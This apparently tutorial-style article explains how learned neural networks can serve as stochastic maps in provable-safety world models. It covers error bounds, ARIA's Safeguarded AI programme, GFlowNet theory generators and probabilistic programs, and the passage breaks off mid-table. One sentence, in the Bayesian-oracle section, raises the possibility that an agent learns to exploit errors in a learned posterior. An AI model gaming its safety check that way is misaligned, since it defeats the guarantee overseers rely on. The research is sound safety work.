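# Treating learned neural networks as components of formally specified probabilistic world models

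## What it means to treat a neural network as a stochastic map

A world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings change, used to predict the results of actions. Engineers write such models by hand for aircraft controllers, and scientists write them for epidemics and particle collisions. If every part of a model has a precise probabilistic meaning, a proof can bound the probability of a harmful outcome, such as a crash. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes to build AI safety on such proofs. It also concedes that people may not be able to write an accurate enough model of an economy or an ecosystem by hand, in which case machine learning must supply it.

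The parts of the model may then include neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets from data. Nobody specifies in advance exactly what it will compute, so someone has to state what kind of mathematical object it is before using it in a proof. The usual choice is a stochastic map, which assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs.

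### Stochastic maps and how they join

Suppose a model predicts from the night's weather whether a road will be icy in the morning. The map f has two possible inputs and two possible outputs, so all of it fits in a small table.

| Weather | Icy road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| No frost | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each row is a probability distribution, so it sums to one. Another map, g, takes the state of the road to the stopping distance of a car.

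| Road | Long stop | Short stop |
|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dry | 0.05 | 0.95 |

To get from weather to stopping distance, one sums over the variable in the middle. After a frost, the probability of a long stop is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575. In general:

(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x)

*Markov Categories and Entropy* (Perrone, 2022) calls this rule for composing two stochastic maps the Chapman–Kolmogorov formula. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum, and mathematicians usually call the map a Markov kernel. *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (Cornish, 2024) describes the same operation as a program that draws y from the first map, feeds it to the second, draws z and returns z.

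Joining the maps this way assumes that the stopping distance depends on the weather only through the state of the road, and that the two maps have independent sources of randomness. If frost also hardens the tyres, g needs the weather as an extra input, so the model has to send the weather to both maps.

String diagrams show how stochastic maps are connected. Boxes represent the maps, and wires carry values between them. Boxes in a row run one after the other, and boxes side by side run independently. A wire that forks copies its value, and a wire that ends discards its value, which means summing over it. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) shows that string diagrams can represent both the computational graphs of neural networks and the cause-and-effect networks used in statistics.

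A Markov category is the algebra behind the drawings. It consists of spaces and maps, with rules for joining the maps in sequence and in parallel and for copying and discarding values. Running a map and discarding its output must also be the same as discarding the input. For tables, this means each row sums to one. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence and theorems*, gave the idea its current form, following work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs. Fritz likens ordinary measure-theoretic probability to programming in machine code, and the new axioms to a higher-level language. A theorem that follows from the axioms holds for finite tables, Gaussian noise and many other cases. It can even hold where there are no probabilities. For example, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, work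 in a Markov category whose maps only list which outputs are possible.

Copying also gives a test for randomness. If we run f after a frost and copy the result, the two copies always agree. If we instead copy the weather and run f independently on each copy, the two results agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A map is deterministic exactly when these procedures give the same distribution for every input, that is, when it commutes with copying. The deterministic finite tables are those with only zeros and ones, which represent ordinary functions. When two later components of a model need the same random output, calling the random component twice gives a different model from calling it once and copying the result.

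### From a network to a map

*Category Theory in Machine Learning* (Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson, 2021) treats an untrained model as a map with two inputs, parameters and data. Training fixes the parameters, leaving a map from data to predictions.

The simplest trained network always returns the same output for the same input. A network that estimates a vehicle's position from a camera image often works like this. Such a network is a deterministic map, which puts all the probability for a given input on a single output.

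Image generators and many learned simulators take random numbers U as well as an input x. Each draw of U gives an output f(x, U), and the stochastic map sends x to the distribution of those outputs. Cornish treats the function and its noise together as one "stochastic neural network". The distribution exists even if nobody can calculate the probability of a particular output, which is common for samplers. Fritz shows that any finite probability table, and any linear map with Gaussian noise, can be written in this form, as a random draw followed by a deterministic function. Whether this holds for all measurable spaces was an open question when Fritz wrote.

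Other networks output the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a variance or, for language models, a list of probabilities. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) breaks the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) into three Markov kernels. An embedding turns the text so far into vectors, a backbone turns these into a final hidden state, and an output head turns that state into a distribution over the vocabulary.

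Whether a language model is a deterministic or a stochastic map depends on what we take as its output. The map from text to a list of next-token probabilities is deterministic. If the output is the next token itself, the map is stochastic unless the surrounding program always picks the most probable token.

### What a network computes and whether it is right

Specifying the whole program, and not only the weights, therefore determines which map a network computes. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel, a learned world model, for a toy task in which a point moves between two rooms, and also tested the weights released with the original model. With the pixel scaling from the original training code, the released network's one-step prediction error was 0.41 times that of a baseline in which nothing ever moves. With raw pixel values, it was 5.1 times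 the baseline's error. Changing the scaling changed the map even though the weights stayed the same, and the scaling was not in any released configuration file.

A stochastic map can be well defined without matching the world. The table f is well defined even if it gives ice after a frost a probability of 0.7 and the real probability is 0.9. A diagram of the network does not show whether the map is accurate. Tull and colleagues insist on distinguishing structure in the model from structure in the phenomenon, and point out that individual neurons may have no meaning to an outsider.

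Baltieri and colleagues define exactly what it means for one system to model another when both are deterministic and move in discrete steps. In the simplest case, there must be a translation from the states of the larger system onto those of the smaller. Updating the larger system and then translating must give the same result as translating and then updating the smaller one. A twelve-hour clock models a twenty-four-hour clock in this sense. But checking the definition requires the update rules of both systems, and nobody has the update rule for most of the world. A learned network will also rarely satisfy the definition exactly.

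Shiebler and colleagues remark that combinations of components in complex machine-learning systems tend to be poorly understood mathematically, even though the components themselves are mostly well understood. A proof about the combined model can be valid even if one of its stochastic maps is wrong about roads. To apply such a proof to real roads, one needs a measure of distance to quantify how wrong the map is.

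### Three distances between distributions

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions p and q give to any event. For a finite set of outcomes it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

d(p, q) = max_S |p(S) − q(S)| = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

If p gives ice a probability of 0.7 and q gives it 0.6, the total variation distance between them is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0 to 1. It is useful for safety work because the harmful outcome is itself an event, so a distance of 0.1 means that the probabilities p and q give to harm differ by at most 0.1.

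KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected log ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

For the same pair, the divergence is about 0.0216, or 0.0226 with p and q swapped, so it is not symmetric. It is infinite if some outcome has positive probability under p and zero probability under q.

Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. If each distribution is a heap of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the earth has to move to turn one heap into the other.

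In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) compare KL divergence, total variation distance and Wasserstein distance on one example. An object moves left or right by a fixed amount, with equal probability, and the model has the amount slightly wrong. If the true step is 1 metre and the model's is 1.01 metres, the two distributions from a known starting point share no outcomes, so the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 metres. They conclude that Wasserstein distance best fits the intuitive idea of a close approximation.

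That is fair for prediction, but less so for proofs about thresholds. If there is a cliff edge 1.005 metres away on each side, the real object never goes over and the model's object always does, although the Wasserstein distance is tiny. A small Wasserstein distance limits the error in quantities that vary smoothly with position, but it does not by itself limit the error in the probability of an event.

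All of these compare distributions, whereas a stochastic map has one distribution for each input. Perrone defines the distance between two maps as the largest distance between their output distributions for any input.

### How errors add up along a chain

Let f′ and g′ be learned approximations of f and g. We can bound the distance between the learned chain (f′ then g′) and the true chain (f then g) by comparing both with a hybrid, f′ followed by the true g.

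The first comparison is between the true chain and the hybrid, which both end in the same map, g. Passing two distributions through the same map cannot increase their total variation distance, because the probability of any final event is an average of its probabilities given each middle value, all of which lie between 0 and 1. Changing the distribution of the middle value shifts such an average by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The total variation distance between the true chain and the hybrid is therefore at most d(f, f′).

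Now take the hybrid and the learned chain. They share the same middle values and differ only in what happens next, which costs at most d(g, g′). Since total variation obeys the triangle inequality, the two costs add:

d(g ∘ f, g′ ∘ f′) ≤ d(f, f′) + d(g, g′)

In the road example, suppose f′ gives ice after a frost a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, and g′ gives a long stop on ice a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.8, with everything else correct. The true probability of a long stop after a frost is 0.575, while the hybrid gives 0.50 and the learned chain gives 0.47. The total error is 0.105, which is within the bound of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.

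Repeating the argument covers a chain of any length, and Perrone extends it to any string diagram. The distance between two diagrams with the same wiring is at most the sum of the distances between their corresponding boxes. The KL divergence also has this property, although it does not obey the triangle inequality. Not every divergence does. Perrone gives a counterexample with the Tsallis divergence, a relative of KL, in which the parts differ by a total of 1.175 and the compositions by 1.250.

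In a world model, the chain is often a single learned simulator whose output becomes its next input. With an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 0.20 after 20 steps. After 100 steps it reaches 1, which holds for any two distributions, so the bound is uninformative from then on. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.01 over 1,000 steps using this bound, the error per step must be at most 0.00001.

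A sharper calculation helps a little. The additive bound counts a fresh 0.01 at every step, even for probability that has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the two distributions still share. If the total variation error per step is at most e, each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap, so after t steps:

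distance ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^t

With e = 0.01, the bound 1 − (1 − e)^t is 0.182 after 20 steps and 0.634 after 100. No better bound is possible from e alone, because some models reach it exactly. For example, if a system stays in one state forever, and its model moves to another state with probability e at each step and never returns, the distance between them after t steps equals the bound.

The "simulation lemma" in the title is the standard version of the additive argument in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximise reward. It bounds the error in expected total reward rather than in the probability of an event. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, so the total is at most 100. If the rewards are known exactly and e = 0.01, the old lemma allows an error of 99. Lobel and Parr's version allows 49.7, still about half the maximum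 total.

A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses the same reasoning. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and that a policy is proven safe relative to the model. One should then believe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n that the policy is safe in the real world, a bound of about 0.82 for ε = 0.01 and n = 20. They offer this as a very simple example of weakening a guarantee to account for model uncertainty. They take ε as given, but for a learned component, most of the work is in getting a trustworthy ε.

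Wasserstein errors behave differently, because a map can push nearby points apart. Asadi and colleagues therefore need a Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If each step has a Wasserstein error of at most Δ, then after n steps the error is at most:

Δ (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

Their theorem uses the smaller of the K values for the true dynamics and the model, and it applies to models that pick a deterministic update at random, independently of the current state. With Δ = 0.01 and 20 steps, the bound is 0.09 for K = 0.9, 0.20 for K = 1, 0.57 for K = 1.1 and over 10,000 for K = 2. So a model with a small one-step Wasserstein error can still be useless for long predictions if the dynamics stretch distances.

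### Where the errors have to be small

The 0.01 bound in these total variation calculations is a strong condition because the learned map's output distribution must lie within 0.01 of the true one for every possible input. Without further assumptions, no finite number of test cases can establish that for a network that takes camera images.

The derivation needs only a bound on the average error of g′ over the inputs that the learned chain produces, which is a weaker condition than a bound on its worst-case error. In the example, the hybrid and the learned chain both draw their middle values from f′, which produces ice with probability 0.6. Since g′ is wrong by 0.05 on icy roads and right on dry ones, the two chains differ by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If the hybrid is instead f followed by g′, the average is over the inputs that the true chain produces. Perrone's proof for total variation contains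 such an average, one line before the worst case replaces it.

Both versions appear in reinforcement learning. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the simulation lemma with the error averaged over the states and actions a policy visits in the learned model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) averages the error over trajectories of the true dynamics.

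Both averages are hard to obtain. A learned simulator can generate any number of its own states, but averaging over them requires knowing what the world would do from each one, including states that no real vehicle has ever been in. Averaging over the true chain requires running the policy in the real world, which is a problem if the proof was meant to decide whether doing so is safe.

An ordinary test set supplies neither of them, because it usually comes from the same source as the training data, and the finished system may operate under different conditions. Suppose one night in a hundred in the test data is frosty, and the learned road model is completely wrong on those nights and perfect on the rest. Its average error is 0.01, so the formula gives an error of at most 0.20 after 20 steps. But in a cold January, the error can be 1 after the first step.

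*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes the same failure in control engineering, where a model with a small training error can still produce a poor controller. The controller can lead to a different distribution of states from the one in the training data, and the model may be inaccurate on those states. This is worse than ordinary sampling error because a planner searches for actions that the model predicts will work well, and some actions look good only because the model is wrong about them.

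In recent two-room experiments, Singh compared three trained versions of the model whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but the least accurate did best for distant ones, reaching 80% of them under the longer time limit, against 26% and 14% for the others. Those two finished farther from the goal, on average, than an agent that moved at random. The experiments used one toy environment and a single training seed for each version that Singh trained, and they measured error as squared error between internal representations rather than total variation distance. The results do not contradict the bound, but they show that a one-step score on held-out data may reveal little about a long chain.

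*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews remedies for compounding errors, such as planning at several time scales and returning regularly to real observations, and finds that none of them removes the problem. Better mathematical analysis will not remove it either, since the bound is already tight. *Agnostic System Identification* instead changes how the data are collected. Its method alternates between fitting the model and collecting new data, some by running a good policy for the current model on the real system and some from a fixed exploration distribution. This brings the test inputs closer to those the policy will encounter, but the method only works where running an unproven policy on the real system is acceptable.

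## What the Safeguarded AI programme and Guaranteed Safe AI ask of learned components

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to give AI systems proofs of the kind that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, was its founding director. ARIA's first call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was for a mathematical language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, safety requirements, neural controllers and proofs. A proof would have to show that, for every world model in a class, the probability of harm stays below a limit that society chooses.

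### A language for networks and everything around them

ARIA wanted the language to cover most of the models that scientists and engineers already use, including differential equations, Markov chains and causal models. It also listed autoregressive language models, which generate text one token at a time, and score-based generative models, which turn random noise into an image or other object by removing the noise in small steps. Both kinds of trained network are stochastic maps, so they can in principle be parts of a world model.

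Because some uncertainty comes without probabilities, ARIA also asked for nondeterminism, where a model allows several outcomes without giving odds for them. A credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions, combines nondeterminism with probability. For example, a road model could allow the probability of ice after a frost to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

The language also had to express three relations between models, including exact simulation and bounded behavioural distance. Exact simulation means that two models behave identically once their states are matched. A bounded behavioural distance lets them differ by up to a stated amount. To measure this difference, ARIA suggested the Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance, which extends Wasserstein distance to sets of distributions.

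Sound abstraction relates a detailed model to a coarser one, which must allow everything that the detailed model can do. Dalrymple and colleagues define it for a detailed system with states X and update rule f, and a coarse system with states A and update rule g. A relation a links each detailed state to the coarse states that can represent it. The abstraction is sound if:

f then a ⪯ a then g

The left side updates the detailed system and then translates the result, while the right side translates first and then updates the coarse system. The symbol ⪯ means the right side must include every behaviour on the left, though it may include more.

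Suppose a car moves between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per step, and the coarse model records only which one-metre cell it is in. A car in cell 3, which runs from 3 to 4 metres, can end up anywhere from 3.5 to 5.5 metres, so a sound model must allow cells 3, 4 and 5. After three steps the coarse model allows cells up to 9, but the car cannot get past 8.5 metres. A proof in the coarse model that the car stays out of cell 10 over those steps therefore also holds for the car, but no such proof is possible for cell 9, even though the car cannot reach it either.

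The same applies to probabilities. If the probability of ice after a frost can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, the probability of a long stop is between 0.50 and 0.65. We can safely use 0.65 as an upper bound as long as the real probability of ice is between 0.6 and 0.8.

Each of these relations holds between two models, so using such a relation to check a model against the world again requires a description of the world.

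Finally, ARIA wanted the language to handle a network with 10^8 parameters without treating it as a black box. Many networks are piecewise affine, which means they split their inputs into regions and apply a linear formula plus a constant in each. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1) returns 0 up to x = 0.5 and 2x − 1 after that. This formula is enough to prove that inputs between 0 and 1 never give an output above 1. Black-box testing could not prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs to try. A network with 10^8 parameters combines a huge number of such units, but it is small by current standards. Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 language model, has about 700 times as many parameters.

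ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists 22 theory projects. Several are on string diagrams and categorical probability, and one is on efficient tensor calculations for verifying networks.

### The change of programme

ARIA had planned to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine-learning side of the programme. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled this because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to the modelling and proof tools instead. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, and its current *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million.

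This makes the problem of learned world models less pressing for the programme. The behaviour of software follows largely from its code and the rules of the programming language, so proofs about it rely less on a network's predictions. The revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* by Nora Ammann, the new director, still lists epidemiology, climate and economics as areas for later work. Ammann suggests that the goal there may have to shift from correctness to consistency, although a consistent model of an epidemic can still predict the wrong number of cases.

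The new thesis still requires the language to represent neural networks, because the systems to verify may contain them. Ammann calls this "less a semantic challenge than a practical one", reasoning that a network is a continuous function, which the language can already express. The practical challenge is to expose the network's tensors (its arrays of numbers) so that software can store and analyse them efficiently.

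This is a nearly correct account of what a network computes. Stochastic maps also cover samplers, which need a source of noise, and programs that always pick the most probable token, which can jump from one output to another when their input barely changes.

Ammann's example is a neural controller, which maps sensor readings to commands. Once a proof includes the controller's exact function, it requires no further information about the controller, because other parts of the model describe the road or the power grid. A learned part of the world model, however, represents something outside the computer. If a network forecasts infections, better access to its tensors would help to prove what it will forecast, but not whether the forecast will be correct.

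Some learned components avoid this difficulty. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system, and if the number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable. Such functions are often too hard to find by hand, so researchers train networks to find them, and a small trusted program checks the result and rejects it if the training went wrong. The check still uses a model of the system, so any mistakes in the model carry over to the check. Ammann also wants monitors that compare observations with the world model at run time. These could expose a bad model, but only once the system is in use.

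### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, according to how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models they have written |
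| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
| 5 | None; the safety requirement must hold in every possible world |

Level 4 uses physics as the description of the world that sound abstraction needs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to take an immense amount of computation, and note that physical laws alone are not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Where a model has to include people, they suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of those behaviours. This avoids predicting what people will do, but makes the proof harder.

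At Level 2, the network is not itself the world model. It generates candidate theories, each with explicit causes, effects and probabilities. Ideally it produces each theory T as often as the data D support it, according to Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) P(D | T)

P(T) is the prior, the probability of the theory before seeing the data, and P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The result, P(T | D), is the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" built around a world model of this kind, with a second component that uses the theories to answer questions.

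One tool for learning the posterior is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, the subject of Deleu's *Generative Flow Networks* (2025). It builds a theory step by step, for example by adding one causal arrow at a time to a diagram. One can picture water flowing from the empty diagram, through partial diagrams, to the finished theories. The amount that should arrive at theory T is its reward, R(T) = P(T) P(D | T). For each step from a diagram s to a larger diagram s′, training tries to make two estimates of the flow agree:

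F(s) P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) P_B(s | s′)

F is the flow through a diagram, P_F is the probability of taking the step when building forwards, and P_B is the probability of undoing it when working backwards. If the equation holds everywhere and the flow into each finished theory equals its reward, the network generates theories with probability proportional to their rewards. If there were only three possible theories, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the network would generate them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network never has to add up the rewards of all possible theories, which may be too numerous to list.

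### The credence test

Dalrymple and colleagues propose testing a Level 2 generator by checking that it assigns sufficient probability to specific human-written models. The definition sets no threshold for what is sufficient. The test can catch a faulty generator, such as one that almost never produces a published epidemic model that the data strongly support.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different programs can express the same causal model, so the tester has to add up the credence of all the versions. If the generator learned from text that includes the published model, it may be repeating the model rather than inferring it from the data.

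A generator can also pass the test without giving a useful safety bound. Suppose it puts 0.2 on a known epidemic model and 0.8 on theories that nobody has examined. The harmful outcome is that hospitals overflow, which has probability p under the known model. Under the other theories it could be anything up to 1, so all one can prove is:

P(overflow) ≤ 0.2p + 0.8

With a credence of c in the known model, the bound is cp + (1 − c). If p is 0.01, a credence of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.802, and a bound of 0.05 would require a credence of about 0.96. A bound of one in a million would require a credence of at least 0.999999 even if p were 0, and with that much credence one could simply use the known model.

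The figure of 0.8 comes from assuming the worst about the unexamined theories. A program could instead draw many theories from the generator, compute the probability of overflow under each and take the average. If the average is 0.02 and the generator's distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the exact posterior, the probability of overflow under the exact posterior is at most 0.07, apart from sampling error. The argument then depends on justifying the 0.05 bound.

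### Whether more training gives the right posterior

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that more computation, through a larger network or longer training, should bring the generator to the true posterior, the exact result of Bayes' rule for the given prior and data. Another option is sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of candidate theories, copying those that predict new data well and dropping the rest. Its results converge as the population grows. Sampling can also provide an estimate of the network's error.

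Training does not always get there. In experiments in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023), some GFlowNets still fell short of the target distribution's average reward after extensive training. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that helps to explain when a low training loss means an accurate sampler. If q is the sampler's distribution and π is the target, then:

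KL(q ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ q) ≤ c √(2κL)

L is the average loss, which measures how much the two estimates of the flow disagree. The constant c is at most 2 when the loss covers whole building sequences. The coverage ratio κ depends on how often training visits the sequences where the forward and backward distributions differ. It is at least 1, and is infinite if training never visits one of those sequences.

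With a loss of 0.0001 and the best possible coverage, the right side is 0.028, and Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 0.084. If κ is 10,000, the same loss allows a distance of up to 0.84. So a generator that trains on its own proposals could reach a low loss because it never proposes the theories it gets wrong. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution needed to calculate κ is unavailable in practice.

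The network may also be unable to represent the posterior. Many GFlowNets use graph neural networks, which pass messages between neighbouring nodes and cannot distinguish certain graphs. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) prove that for some simple targets, no GFlowNet with a standard graph neural network can sample correctly, however long it trains. Giving the network information about the states one step ahead extends the range of distributions it can learn. They also show that popular metrics, such as the number of high-reward objects found, can miss errors in the distribution. Their alternative compares the sampler with its target on many small subsets of the possible outputs, and it tracks the true error closely with up to a thousand times less computation.

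This makes the reply more credible, since there is now a practical way to estimate the sampler's error. But that error is relative to the posterior that the prior and data define. If the generator can't produce a correct theory, even the exact posterior will be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that by allowing causal models to be programs of any length. They require at least one of these programs to be correct, and argue that every known scientific model can be written as a program. But their prior falls exponentially with program length. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory 100 bits longer than its rival starts with about 10^−30 times the rival's weight, and the data have to make up the difference. They prove their safety result relative to the posterior, and leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They specify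 the pipeline that would prepare the data only as a list of requirements.

### Using the most cautious plausible theory

Averaging over theories can hide a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore use the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δP(T*), where P(T*) is the prior probability of the true theory, then the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is an upper bound on the real one.

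In the epidemic example, a theory with a credence of 0.001 that assigns overflow a probability of 1 adds only 0.001 to the average, but it raises the cautious bound to 1 if it stays in the plausible set.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested this rule in a game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward causes an explosion. The agent started with equal priors on 1,024 candidate theories, only one of which was true, so a 95% guarantee needed an α below about 0.00005. The rule blocked almost every action when α was close to 0 and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to 1. In between, it did about as well as averaging. The game was small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list the effect of errors in a learned posterior as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit those errors.

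### Language models as authors of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having language models write world models as probabilistic programs, which can draw random values and condition on data. ARIA had a similar plan. Its 2024 call funded only the theory, but outlined a separate part of the programme to develop AI systems proficient in the new modelling language. Dalrymple's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) describes machine-learning systems that refine world models and learn from a verifier's feedback.

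The proof is about the program, which has an exact meaning, and the language model's weights matter only because they produced the program's text. An expert can read an epidemic program and object that its patients recover too quickly, which is much harder to do with a table of weights. Dalrymple and colleagues would place such a program at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They regard predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges.

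In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B read short scenarios and wrote programs for them in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. The researchers ran the programs to get probability distributions for a set of questions. They compared these distributions with people's answers, the language model's own direct answers and, for part of the study, the results of hand-crafted models.

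This comes close to the credence test, but it compares the models' answers rather than measuring how likely the generator was to write the hand-crafted model. Two models can agree on every test question and still disagree about an action that no question covered. The experiments also used human judgement as their standard, because they studied how people reason, so a program could meet that standard by matching people's expectations even when those expectations are wrong.

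## Samplers and densities in probabilistic programs

Llama-3.1-70B wrote its small world models in WebPPL, one of many probabilistic programming languages. Programs in these languages describe how data could have arisen, and an inference algorithm works back from the actual data to the random choices behind it. A trained network can make some of these choices. Which inference algorithms can use the network depends on whether it provides samples, a density or both.

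### What inference algorithms need from a part

*Variational Program Inference* (Harik and Shazeer, 2010) gives a small example in which someone rolls three fair dice, reports a total of 7, and we want the probability that the first die shows a 5. Of the 216 equally likely rolls, 15 add up to 7, and one of those starts with a 5, so the probability is 1/15.

The simplest algorithm, rejection sampling, runs the program many times and keeps the runs that match the evidence. It only needs samples of the dice, but it throws away 93% of the runs here. If the evidence were a whole photograph, it would throw away practically all of them.

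Importance sampling wastes less. A second program, the guide, makes the choices instead, and each run gets a weight:

w = P(x) P(e | x) / G(x)

P(x) is the probability of the choices x under the model, P(e | x) is the probability of the evidence given those choices, and G(x) is the probability that the guide makes them. An ideal guide picks each of the 15 matching rolls with probability 1/15. Every weight is then 15/216, exactly the probability of the evidence. If the guide never picks a 5, the estimated probability of a 5 is zero however many runs there are. Harik and Shazeer note that a guide with such gaps gives only a lower bound on the probability of the evidence, here 14/216.

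So a guide must provide both a sample and its density. A part of the model must provide a density at whatever value the guide proposes, or at the observed value if its output is the evidence. The one exception is when the guide makes a choice by running the model's own part. The same factor then appears in both P(x) and G(x) and cancels, so a sampler is enough.

Variational inference adjusts the guide until it is close to the posterior. Becker, Lew and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference*, describe the most common objective, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. For a guide distribution q, a model p and data y, it is:

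ELBO = E[ln p(x, y) − ln q(x)] = ln p(y) − KL(q(x) ‖ p(x | y))

The expectation is over samples x from the guide. KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is at most ln p(y). Adjusting q to raise the ELBO brings the guide closer to the posterior. We can estimate the middle expression using samples from the guide and densities from both programs, without computing the posterior.

### Five kinds of generative network

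All five kinds of network define stochastic maps, but they differ in whether they also supply a density.

| Network | Samples | Density of an output |
|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | Yes | Not available |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Lower bound on its logarithm |
| Normalizing flow | Yes | Exact |
| Autoregressive model | Yes, one token at a time | Exact, one token at a time |
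| Diffusion model | Yes, after many steps | Approximate, with further computation |

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a second network that learns to tell the generator's outputs from real data. Training never uses a density for the generator's outputs, and often they don't have one. Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into an image of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, which is 12,288 numbers. Its possible outputs form a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in the space of all images, so the outputs have no density on that space.

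A variational autoencoder draws a hidden vector z from a standard normal distribution. A decoder network turns z into the parameters of a distribution, from which the program draws the output x. The density of the pair (z, x) is a simple product, but the density of x alone is an integral over every possible z, which is usually too hard to compute. A second network, the encoder, estimates which z produced a given x. Using the encoder as the guide in the ELBO gives a lower bound on the log density of x.

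A normalizing flow is an invertible function f applied to noise z with a known density. To find the density of an output, one inverts the function and corrects for how much it stretches space:

ln p(x) = ln p_Z(z) − ln |det ∂f/∂z|, where z = f⁻¹(x)

For example, f(z) = 2z + 1 spreads the same probability over twice the length, which halves the density. Designers build flows from layers that make the determinant quick to compute. The drawback is that the noise must have as many dimensions as the output.

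An autoregressive model, such as a language model, multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens to get the probability of a sequence. If it gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the pair has a probability of 0.1. This is the probability of one token sequence, and the same text may be tokenized in other ways. Sampling settings such as temperature also change the distribution, so the density calculation must use the same settings as the sampler.

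A diffusion model is a score-based generative model, like those on ARIA's list. Its network trains on data with added noise and estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data and points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Each denoising step moves the sample using the score and usually adds a little new noise. The density of the final output is hard to compute directly because it is an integral over all the paths that lead to that output. A common workaround is to replace the sampler with a deterministic version, a continuous-time flow, and numerically compute how much the flow stretches space. This gives the density of the deterministic sampler, which can differ from that of the random one if the learned score is imperfect.

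### An output with no density

Even a single network unit can have an output with no ordinary density. If z follows a standard normal distribution and the unit outputs max(0, z), every negative z becomes 0, so the output is exactly 0 with probability one half. An ordinary density measures probability per unit of length, and a point has no length, so no such density can assign the point 0 a probability of one half.

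Suppose the correct output was z itself. The three distances from the first section then give very different impressions of the error.

| Distance | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.5 | The output is exactly 0 with probability 0.5 instead of 0 |
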